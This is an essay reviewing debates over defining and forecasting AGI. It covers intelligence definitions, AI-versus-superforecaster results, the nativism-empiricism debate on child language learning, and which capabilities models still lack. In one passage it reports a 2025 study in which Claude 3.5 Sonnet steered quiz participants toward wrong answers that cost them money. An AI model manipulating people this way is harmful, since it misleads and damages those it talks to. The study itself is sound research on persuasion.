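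Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

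The point about invention is the better of the two. A computer that tried every possible program, shortest first, could also learn a great deal in theory, but it would take longer than the age of the universe to learn anything interesting. Forecasters need to know what a system can learn with the chips and data that companies will have. LeCun's chess example also gives his position little support. It shows that human abilities have limits, but a machine could still match people at everything they do for a living.

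LeCun doubts short timelines for a different reason. He called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional" because he thinks the real world is far too complicated for language models to capture by turning it into tokens. He could think this even if he believed human intelligence was perfectly general.

### Ability as the mastery of tools

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people owe their abilities more to their tools and institutions than to their biology. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they suggest that a time traveller from the prehistoric savanna couldn't predict elections. Modern forecasters have much the same brains, but they also have polls, statistics and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think advances in AI often make people more capable too. They therefore prefer to ask about power, the ability to modify one's environment,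 and they doubt that anyone can rank different species on a single scale of intelligence.

On this view, there may be no identifiable date when AI overtakes people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we won't necessarily know whether "AGI" has been built, even in hindsight.

Scott Alexander replied to them in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He cites a tongue-in-cheek paper that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the claim that minds can't be compared, but it doesn't address the claim about tools, since a team of people with good software may be much harder to beat than one person alone.

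### Three hard cases

The five conceptions can be compared by applying them to the same three machines. The first is a chess engine. The second proves famous theorems but does office work unevenly, which roughly describes the leading models of late 2026. The third is a hypothetical machine that knows almost everything ever written but needs thousands of examples to learn a procedure that a trainee would learn from three. Legg and Hutter discuss chess engines, and LeCun discusses chess. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

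| | Chess engine | Theorem prover | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Much higher, but nobody can compute it | Modest, since facts about Earth help in few environments |
| Chollet | Skill without intelligence | Depends how far the proofs go beyond its training | Low |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Close to 0% | Full marks for mathematics, gaps elsewhere | As much as 90% |
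| LeCun | Far better than humans at one specialised task | Specialised too | Not intelligent |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A tool | A tool, to be judged by what people do with it | A tool |

No one considers IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to be AGI. It earned a high reward in chess, but Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives little weight to fairly complex environments like chess, and Deep Blue earned little reward anywhere else.

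The forecasters' definitions differ more on the theorem prover. Hendrycks and colleagues measure models against a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics by that standard in 2025, so proving a famous conjecture adds nothing to a model's score. Under Chollet's definition, the prover could earn a lot of credit, since nobody can memorise a proof that doesn't yet exist. LeCun's view is slightly harder to apply. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun thinks real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. An unproved theorem is a new problem, but the model had already trained on a great deal of mathematics.

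Forecasters disagree most about the slow learner. Hendrycks and colleagues could give it an AGI score of 90% if memory storage were its only failing, while Chollet and LeCun would hardly call it intelligent. It could still meet LEAP's definition of AGI if a company could afford thousands of examples for every occupation, because that definition depends on how well a system does people's jobs, not how it learned them.

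### Can AI beat human teams at forecasting and persuasion?

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view can be tested. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that the events are partly random, so much of the error in such tasks cannot be removed, and that people already perform close to the limit.

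Alexander agrees that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level, or to think that there is a single human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million. Someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 would have put it at individual superforecasters. Evolution on the savanna didn't select for accurate election forecasts. He concedes, though, that forecasting is a well-chosen example, where people may be nearer the limit than elsewhere.

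Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the argument from evolution assumes the biological view they reject. They accept that the irreducible error can shrink over time, since better polling leads to better forecasts. But they claim that extra computation gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess, so a trained team with simple software can forecast almost as accurately as possible. The restriction to simple software matters because a team allowed to use the best AI could copy its answers and never do worse, which would make the prediction almost impossible to refute.

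AI has improved quickly at forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017, about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

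This does not adequately test the prediction. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated. Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute also warns that its comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The AI systems may also be relying on market prices that ForecastBench shows them. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the site by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given.

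Metaculus runs a closer test, with a live team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the outcome for each season, where a score of zero would mean a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
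| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led a separate Metaculus contest, the summer Cup, on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. By November, Alexander (2026) was saying in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

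The prediction has only narrowly survived, and a tie between AI and trained teams is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out AI doing much better than trained teams, and it hasn't. Alexander expects AI to surpass the human level, so he would expect it to match humans at some point first. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July, he said the answer should start to become clear within a year and be decisive after two.

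Even then it may not tell us much about other abilities. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compares most predictions to guessing next month's weather, where skill hardly helps. AI might reach a low ceiling in forecasting and still far exceed people at most other things. This seems right, since someone could hold a thoroughly biological view of intelligence and still think that elections are mostly noise. A plateau would therefore be weak evidence that human ability comes from tools. A large, lasting AI lead over human teams would be more informative, because it would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had misjudged the ceiling in a case they chose themselves.

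There is less evidence on persuasion, but it looks worse for them. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to take an online quiz while a persuader tried to steer their answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human persuaders who earned bonuses, even when it steered people towards wrong answers that cost them money. However, the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and misleading people about trivia for small sums is quite different from talking them into knowingly acting against their interests. AGI Friday expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things but doubts that it already is at persuasion.

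### Disagreements that remain once the milestone is fixed

Replacing the word "intelligence" with a milestone, such as LEAP's AGI, shows whether a dispute is only about the word. Very little of the argument over whether humans are truly general remains after this replacement. A month after that argument, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that LeCun and Hassabis had each said large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI.

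Forecasters can also share a definition without agreeing on a date. *A Definition of AGI* lists as co-authors both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. Legg's formula didn't commit him to a date either. According to The Decoder, he said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. That forecast concerns ordinary human tasks, to which his formula gives almost no weight.

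Chollet's question about how efficiently a system learns still matters. If a model needs thousands of examples for each new skill, it will master customer service long before it masters merging two hospitals, because there are few examples of such mergers to learn from. People who disagree about how fast learning efficiency is improving will give different dates for AGI as LEAP defines it, whatever they mean by "intelligence".

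Forecasters also disagree about whether a model can work around a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers compensate for absent long-term memory by giving models enormous amounts of text to hold in working memory. They call such workarounds "contortions" and say this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The 27-hour time horizon that METR reported a year later is more than three working days, so the workarounds have worked fairly well so far. But a job that requires remembering what a client said last spring would be a harder test than METR's self-contained tasks.

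Forecasters also still disagree about human limits, but this has surprisingly little effect on this milestone. LEAP's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at the 2025 level, and a system that only ties with the world's best forecasters has already done that in forecasting. AGI in this sense could therefore come soon even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling. They say they expect slow timelines because AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

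## Innate structure versus learning from data

By age five, a child has heard between 6 and 60 million words, depending on the estimate, and can follow a story and argue. Companies train language models on trillions of words. Children may need so few because they are born with the right mental structure, which evolved. In that case, AI may need that structure too, and researchers will have to work out what it is. Or children may just be better general learners, in which case better learning methods or enough data could be enough for AI.

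Nativists hold that minds need rich built-in structure specific to domains such as language or physical objects, while empiricists think general learning from experience supplies most of what a mind knows. The dispute is centuries old, but the linguist Noam Chomsky did the most to shape its modern form.

### Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus

English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child could explain this with either of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which is ungrammatical.

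Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in steps that go roughly as follows:

1. A child has to pick the correct rule out of many possible ones.
2. The speech a child hears is limited and noisy, and it fits many of the wrong rules as well.
3. Children reliably pick the correct rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a purely general learner could do this.
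5. So children must have built-in biases that are specific to language.

For the second step, nativists point out that sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, and that parents rarely explain grammar. For the third, they cite a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, in which children older than about four and a half mostly formed such questions correctly.

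Empiricists usually attack the second step because, as Pearl (2021) puts it, stimulus poverty is essentially a claim about the data available to children. Those data can include indirect evidence. For example, a child who notices that "it" can replace "the dog that is barking" has some reason to think that grammar works on whole phrases. The absence of a kind of sentence can also be evidence, a possibility that Lasnik and Lidz (2016) discuss in connection with Bayesian learning. If a wrong rule allowed a kind of sentence that the child should have heard by now, never hearing one counts against the rule.

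The last step is also weaker than it looks, because children's bias towards some rules over others need not be specific to language. A child who expected hierarchies everywhere, in plans and movements as well as sentences, would also pick the right rule. Gary Marcus, though a nativist himself, accepts this possibility in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

### Core knowledge and what both sides accept

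Nativists make a similar case about the physical and social world. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks infants start with a few systems of "core knowledge". In an email that Marcus quotes, she lists six, covering objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social beings, approximate number, the geometry used for navigation, and the geometry used for recognising things. She doubts there are many more, because an infant with dozens of systems would struggle to work out which to apply.

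Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest. They then put a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen swung through the space where the box should have been than when the box stopped it, which suggests that they expected a hidden object to stay solid. An empiricist can reply that infants could have learned about solid objects by five months, and that they may look longer for reasons other than surprise. Nativists therefore give more weight to evidence from newborns. Marcus cites newly hatched chicks that distinguish the movement of living things from other movement.

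Neither side believes in a blank slate. Marcus describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no innate formats or knowledge, only a minimal algorithm. But any learner that goes beyond its data has to prefer some generalisations to others, so something in it must be innate. Nativists also accept that people learn, and Chomsky's proposed "language acquisition device" is a mechanism for learning.

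The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a moderate empiricism in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He argues that historical empiricists such as John Locke credited the mind with innate faculties, including perception, memory, imagination and attention, but denied that it had innate ideas. Buckner thinks AI should likewise have built-in modules that each do a general job and learn their content from experience. He accepts a memory module that works across subjects, but not a built-in theory of solid objects. The remaining dispute is over how much structure is innate and how closely it is tied to particular domains.

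### Marcus, LeCun and AlphaZero

Marcus and Yann LeCun debated what this meant for AI at New York University in October 2017. Marcus proposed ten things to build in, including representations of objects, causality, cost-benefit analysis and operations over variables. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun said none of the ten needed to be innate.

One of the ten was translational invariance, the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. LeCun had made his name by building this ability into neural networks through a design called convolution, and Marcus likes to quote LeCun's early remark that networks generalise better with more built-in knowledge. Later work supports both men. In 2020, researchers at Google tested the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition system without most of convolution's assumptions. It did slightly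 worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million, as the extra data made up for the missing built-in structure.

DeepMind's game-playing systems were the other test case. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, and the company described it as starting "tabula rasa". Marcus objected that its programmers had supplied the rules, the board's symmetries, convolution and, above all, a method of searching through possible moves. He predicted that a system able to play both board games and Atari video games would probably need more innate machinery than a system for either. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero played both with less innate machinery, because it learned how each game responded to its moves. It still had the built-in search, and DeepMind trained a separate copy for every game.

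In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues recommended ingredients much like Marcus's, including intuitive physics and psychology, without claiming that they had to be innate. They stressed how slowly machines learned. DeepMind's system had played the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a person with two hours of practice. By 2021, EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, had a median score above the human benchmark across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, although it was still terrible at Frostbite.

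### Does pretraining do the work of evolution?

Comparing a child's few million words with a model's trillions may be unfair, because natural selection shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts from random numbers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has called pretraining "crappy evolution". If he is right, the fair comparison is between a child and a model that has already been pretrained. Pretraining would then supply the structure that nativists say is missing, without anyone having to design it.

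Marcus objects to a related claim, that evolution is just learning over a longer period. He says that if "learning" means any change over time, then rock formations learn too. He sees evolution as a way of building machines that contain prior knowledge. His complaint about the word "learning" is fair, but it does little to weaken Karpathy's comparison, since pretraining might also be a way of building in prior knowledge.

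The neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) supports a better objection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore encode general rules for wiring a brain. Zador thinks this limit, the "genomic bottleneck", may help because it favours circuits that generalise.

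Language models have no such bottleneck. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, or over 400 times the capacity of the genome. Evolution had to pass on compact instructions for building a learner, while pretraining can also store a huge number of specific facts. Pretraining could easily produce a system that knows far more than a newborn but is worse at learning new things.

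People who expect AGI soon sometimes cite the genome's small size as support, since the instructions for building a human brain would fit on a memory stick. But short instructions could still take a long time to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

### What models learn from child-sized data

A more direct approach is to train a model on roughly as many words as a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, which has invited researchers since 2023 to train models on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. The training data only loosely matches what children encounter. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first training sets was developmentally plausible and that the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, by Gul, Cotterell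 and colleagues (2026), announces that the 2026 round adds a multilingual track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

Some early entries did better than models trained on far more text. But the organisers of the 2024 round found a strong relationship between an entry's score and the computation used to train it, so part of the saving in data came from using more computation on the same text. This is encouraging for people who believe in scaling, because text is in short supply.

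Yang and colleagues built a test for the constructions that nativists care about most. It consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it finds the grammatical sentence more probable. Guessing would score 50%. Besides yes/no questions, the test covers three constructions:

- Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
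- Binding governs words like "herself", as in "The boy said the girl likes herself".
- "Wanna" can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, mostly on transcribed speech. They filtered the 10-million-word set to remove the sentences that directly demonstrate the correct rules. For comparison, they trained a "5-gram" model, which counts how often each word follows a given four-word sequence. The children's scores come from older experiments in which they had to speak or act something out, so only the trends are comparable.

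| | 5-gram, 10m words | Transformer, 10m words | Transformer, 100m words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 61% | 56% | 52% | 38% (age 3–4) | 80% (4–5) |
| Islands | 58% | 68% | 82% | 55–67% (3–4) | 78–93% (4–5) |
| Binding | 45% | 53% | 73% | 58% (4) | 89% (6) |
| "Wanna" | 77% | 78% | 92% | – | – |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, because even the models trained on 10 million words beat chance on all four constructions. That conclusion is too generous for yes/no questions, the most famous example. A 5-gram model, which looks back only four words, did better than the transformer, and the transformer fell to chance when trained on ten times as much text. The case is stronger for islands and binding. With 50 million words and still no direct examples, the transformer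 scored 65% on binding, against 43% for the 5-gram model. So the input contains more usable evidence than a strict reading of Chomsky's argument allows, but these models learn from it much less well than a six-year-old does.

They also tried giving the models some innate structure. One version was trained on a language of nested brackets before English, another was guided by the grammatical tree of each sentence, and a third began with a short memory that gradually lengthened. The tree-guided version did best on general tests of grammar, but none of the three consistently helped with all four constructions. This is some evidence against the view that built-in syntax would close the gap, although other ways of building it in might work better.

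Neural networks have done somewhat better at learning about the world from modest amounts of data. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with 37,500 utterances the child heard. The network matched a word to the correct picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It learned words such as "ball" without any built-in knowledge of objects, but matching nouns to pictures falls far short of learning grammar. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues reported that a network trained to predict missing parts of videos scored above chance on tests of intuitive physics after training on one week's worth of footage. They presented this as a challenge to the idea that core knowledge has to be innate.

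LeCun also rejects the comparison by word count. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued at a conference in July 2026 that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He usually estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to over 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large model. Visual input may well explain how children learn that cups fall, but it can't fully explain how they learn grammar because, as Yang and colleagues note, blind children acquire language too.

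### Sutton's criticism of language models

Empiricism does not always lead to confidence in language models. Richard Sutton spent his career on systems that learn by trial and error, but he said that language models merely mimic people when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what they were missing in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview. Sutton argued that they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. He also said that they have no goal, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal no answer counts as right.

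Patel suggested that imitation might still give a model a good starting point from which to learn by experience. Sutton replied that a starting point has to be an initial belief about some truth, and that text prediction does not define any such truth. He also doesn't think children begin by imitating. He said infants wave their arms and see what happens, and nobody shows them which muscles to twitch. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out how to hunt and prepare a seal without copying their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to the learning that people share with squirrels.

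Part of this criticism no longer applies to models trained with reinforcement learning. A model that practises on code has a goal, and it gets feedback from whether the code runs. When Patel raised the models' success in mathematics, Sutton said that mathematics is different because its consequences can be computed, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. His objection to models whose weights stay fixed after training, as they mostly do today, is harder to answer. He argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so the system has to keep learning about its particular clients and colleagues.

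Marcus thinks AI has too little built into it. Sutton objects that language models contain too much human knowledge, which in his experience researchers become attached to and then can't give up. But he isn't opposed to prior knowledge in principle. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

### What it takes to get a date

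Sutton considers language models a dead end, but his AGI timeline is not late. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, published when he won the award in 2025, reports that he put the chance of human-like intelligence at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Undated slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute show the same odds, plus a 10% chance that it never comes. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The milestones differ, but Sutton still seems to expect AGI sooner than the typical expert on that panel.

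He reaches that conclusion by also assuming that the missing learning methods are close to being developed. He told Sequoia Capital that networks' tendency to forget old skills as they learn new ones is "totally curable", and that a mind which keeps learning and stays coherent is "within reach". His start-up, Oak Lab, is devoted to building such a mind, so we should expect some optimism from him. LeCun, who is also building an alternative to language models, said in 2024 that it could take years, if not a decade. An empiricist who thought continual learning would take fifty years to solve could agree with both men about how minds work and still expect AGI in the 2070s.

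Timeline estimates also depend on how data-efficient AGI needs to be. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on about a trillion words, some 35,000 times the 30 million that a child might hear by the age of five. Matching the child would take about 15 doublings of efficiency, which means 5 years if efficiency doubles every four months and 30 years if it doubles every two years. This calculation doesn't constrain the timeline of someone who thinks AGI can be less data-efficient than a child.

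A nativist's timeline depends on what they think the missing structure is and how they expect it to be found. If Spelke's six systems were enough, a few good teams might build them into AI within a decade. The psychologist Steven Pinker's list of candidates is much longer, running from intuitive biology to justice and kinship, and a forecaster who thought AI needed most of it could reasonably expect the work to take longer. Marcus wrote in 2018 that he knew of no systematic search for the innate knowledge that would help most across many kinds of problem. AI systems that can run thousands of experiments might complete such a search quickly, so a nativist who believes in automated research can have a short timeline. A nativist who accepts Karpathy's comparison and thinks pretraining has already found the structure can also have a short timeline.

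Chomsky's argument, even if sound, applies only to learners who get as little data as a child does. AI companies can supply more, and for grammar that was enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test that the small transformers failed. A lack of innate structure should therefore delay AGI mainly in work where nobody can supply much more data, and a nativist's predicted date for AGI depends on how much of the economy consists of such work.

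## How hard the missing capabilities are

By late 2026 AI models could win long strategy games, fill in online forms and help mathematicians settle old problems, but they could not do a research institute's routine work to the standard it expects of its staff. How soon AGI arrives depends partly on how many such gaps remain. If there is only one, AGI could arrive soon after somebody closes it, which might happen next year or in 2060. If there are dozens, AGI can't arrive until the last one is closed. But if progress on one gap carries over to the others, closing dozens may take no longer than closing one.

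### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained this with evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills until they feel effortless. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. Evolution has had little time to improve it, so people are bad at it and a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them.

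The paradox came up in 2025 when Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, recorded a debate about why their timelines differed. Erdil used it to predict that if nearly everyone is about equally good at something, it will probably be hard to automate, because evolution has probably optimised it. Chess is the opposite case, since people differ enormously at it. Taking chess programs from club player to world champion level required about 100,000 times as much computation, counting the gains from better software. Barnett suggested assembling IKEA furniture as an example of a skill that most people have but few excel at.

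Erdil conceded that there are exceptions, and some are large. Nearly everyone can recognise a dog and hold a conversation, and neural networks could do both years before they could do research mathematics. The paradox also comes partly from selective attention, because people rarely remark on tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both. The paradox gives some reason to expect AI to acquire a few everyday skills late, but little help in guessing which ones.

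### The debate between Erdil and Barnett

Erdil thought it would be about 35 years before the economy grew by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years. Growth depends on much besides AI's abilities, but Erdil also thought AI that could do any job that can be done remotely was about 30 years away.

They largely agreed about what the models of 2025 couldn't do. Barnett had tried to use OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, for routine chores. It got caught in loops, or got stuck on a page because the button didn't say "next". Erdil cited puzzles set by Colin Fraser, who collects failures of language models. In one, a model can open any of ten files for $1 each, and one file chosen at random contains a password worth $3. Opening the first file costs $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $3, and searching until the password turns up costs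 $5.50 on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but the models usually started opening files.

Erdil took such failures as signs that "agency", the ability to plan, carry out the plan and adapt it, is a separate and harder problem than mathematics. Within five years, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at competitive programming. Their agency had improved far less, and he saw no clear trend to extrapolate. He also thought models kept solving old puzzles but then failing at new ones that a person would find no harder.

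Barnett was more impressed by how quickly models passed each new test. He sketched an argument based on counting the domains AI has mastered: games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics in the mid-2020s. If only three or four remain, AI should master the last in 10 to 15 years.

Erdil replied that training computation had grown by about nine orders of magnitude while those three domains fell, and that it could not keep growing so fast. Nine orders of magnitude for three domains is a thousandfold increase for each. At the rate in Aschenbrenner's count, half an order of magnitude a year, a thousandfold increase takes six years. The same history then gives very different waiting times:

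| Domains left | Years, at one domain every 3.3 years | Years, at a thousandfold increase per domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 20 | 36 |

Erdil did not calculate his own date this way, and he expected growth in computation to slow, which would make the times in the last column even longer. He also thought the list was probably longer than Barnett's, because people tend to notice a gap only after AI has closed the ones before it. Yann LeCun used to ask language models what would happen if someone moved one object on top of another. Models got better at answering, but this did not transform the economy. Researchers also used to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving one would solve everything. Erdil and Barnett agreed that this idea had not proved helpful.

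Barnett reasonably replied to the point about the economy that if a job needs several abilities at once, AI may have little effect until the last one arrives and then suddenly have a large one. Erdil accepted that a small impact so far therefore doesn't imply a long list of missing abilities. Barnett thought the most valuable missing ability was keeping track of a situation over a long time, since models forgot the outline of a conversation within hours and most jobs depend on accumulated background. Erdil agreed that fixing this could be worth trillions of dollars a year, but he considered it a different problem from common sense, because models failed Fraser's puzzles even though the puzzles were short.

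### Do missing ideas set the pace?

Erdil also estimated that a human brain develops using the equivalent of about 10^24 operations. Until about 2022, nobody had trained a model with that much computation, which could explain why AI fell short of people. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much, so a shortage of computation no longer explains the difference, and the brain must use computation much more efficiently.

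Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a stronger conclusion from similar considerations. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) argues that AGI probably requires several ideas that nobody has had yet. In his view, today's models combine a few good ideas with a huge record of human thought, so their skill at things people have already written about is weak evidence that they have whatever allowed people to think of those things originally. More chips and data would improve the models without supplying the missing ideas. He is particularly suspicious of claims that "we just need X", such as memory or planning, because researchers who are missing five ideas may be able to see only the next one.

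One reply is that researchers have been closing the gaps without a great insight. Abram Demski, who debated Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), compared this to whack-a-mole, with critics pointing out weaknesses and developers training them away until, perhaps, none are left. Benson-Tilsen thinks developers can't produce the ability to create new concepts by fixing one weakness at a time. Even so, he was arguing against confidence in short timelines, and he had written in 2023 that people should prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as within ten.

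His argument supports a wide range of dates more strongly than it supports a late date, because if nobody knows how many ideas are missing, the number could be small. AI could also find some of them, as people with very short timelines expect, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Patel on learning from experience

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, thinks the main gap is continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job by doing it. He came to this view after spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away, and giving written notes on her mistakes to the next student, who has also never played. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. An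 employee is useful largely because she builds up context and learns from her own failures, while a model begins each session with the abilities it had when its training ended.

Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Forecasters would usually call that a short timeline, so he is a sceptic only compared with people who expected AGI in 2027.

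Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, told Patel on his podcast that AI could do without the ability to learn on the job. Even if algorithms stopped improving, they said, companies could collect enough data on each white-collar task to automate such work within five years. Patel doubts it because jobs contain too many small skills that matter in only one workplace. His example in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) is a biologist who has to spot a certain kind of cell on slides. A company could train a model to do that, but it would have to do the same for every other small task in that laboratory and in all the others. He also argued that developers, who pay to train models to use spreadsheets and browse the web, would have little reason to do so if models were about to start learning on the job.

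This last argument is weaker than it looks, since a company might pay for such training just to have something to sell next year. In the same essay, Patel predicted that AI companies would release a first form of continual learning in 2026, but that matching humans at it could take another five to ten years. He expects it to improve gradually, as models' ability to learn from examples in their prompts has since GPT-3.

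### Abilities that have since arrived

Erdil said in 2025 that he would change his mind if models showed a clear, rapid trend of improvement in agency, for instance at playing Pokémon games for which they had no walkthrough. At the time, Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in Pokémon Red, although it had been trained on many guides to the game.

Something close to this has happened. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of François Chollet's test, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. By his own standard, Erdil should have shortened his timeline.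 He could still object that games have clear rules and a definite result, and that developers can let a model practise on as many similar games as they like.

Models have also improved at the browsing that frustrated Barnett. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Models also keep track of what they are doing for longer, judging by the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured.

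In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Anthropic's newest model as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still sees important areas where it falls well behind people, but says simple errors are no longer the reason, which makes the gaps harder to describe. If he is right, the puzzles that defeat AI are now harder for people too, unlike the ones Erdil described.

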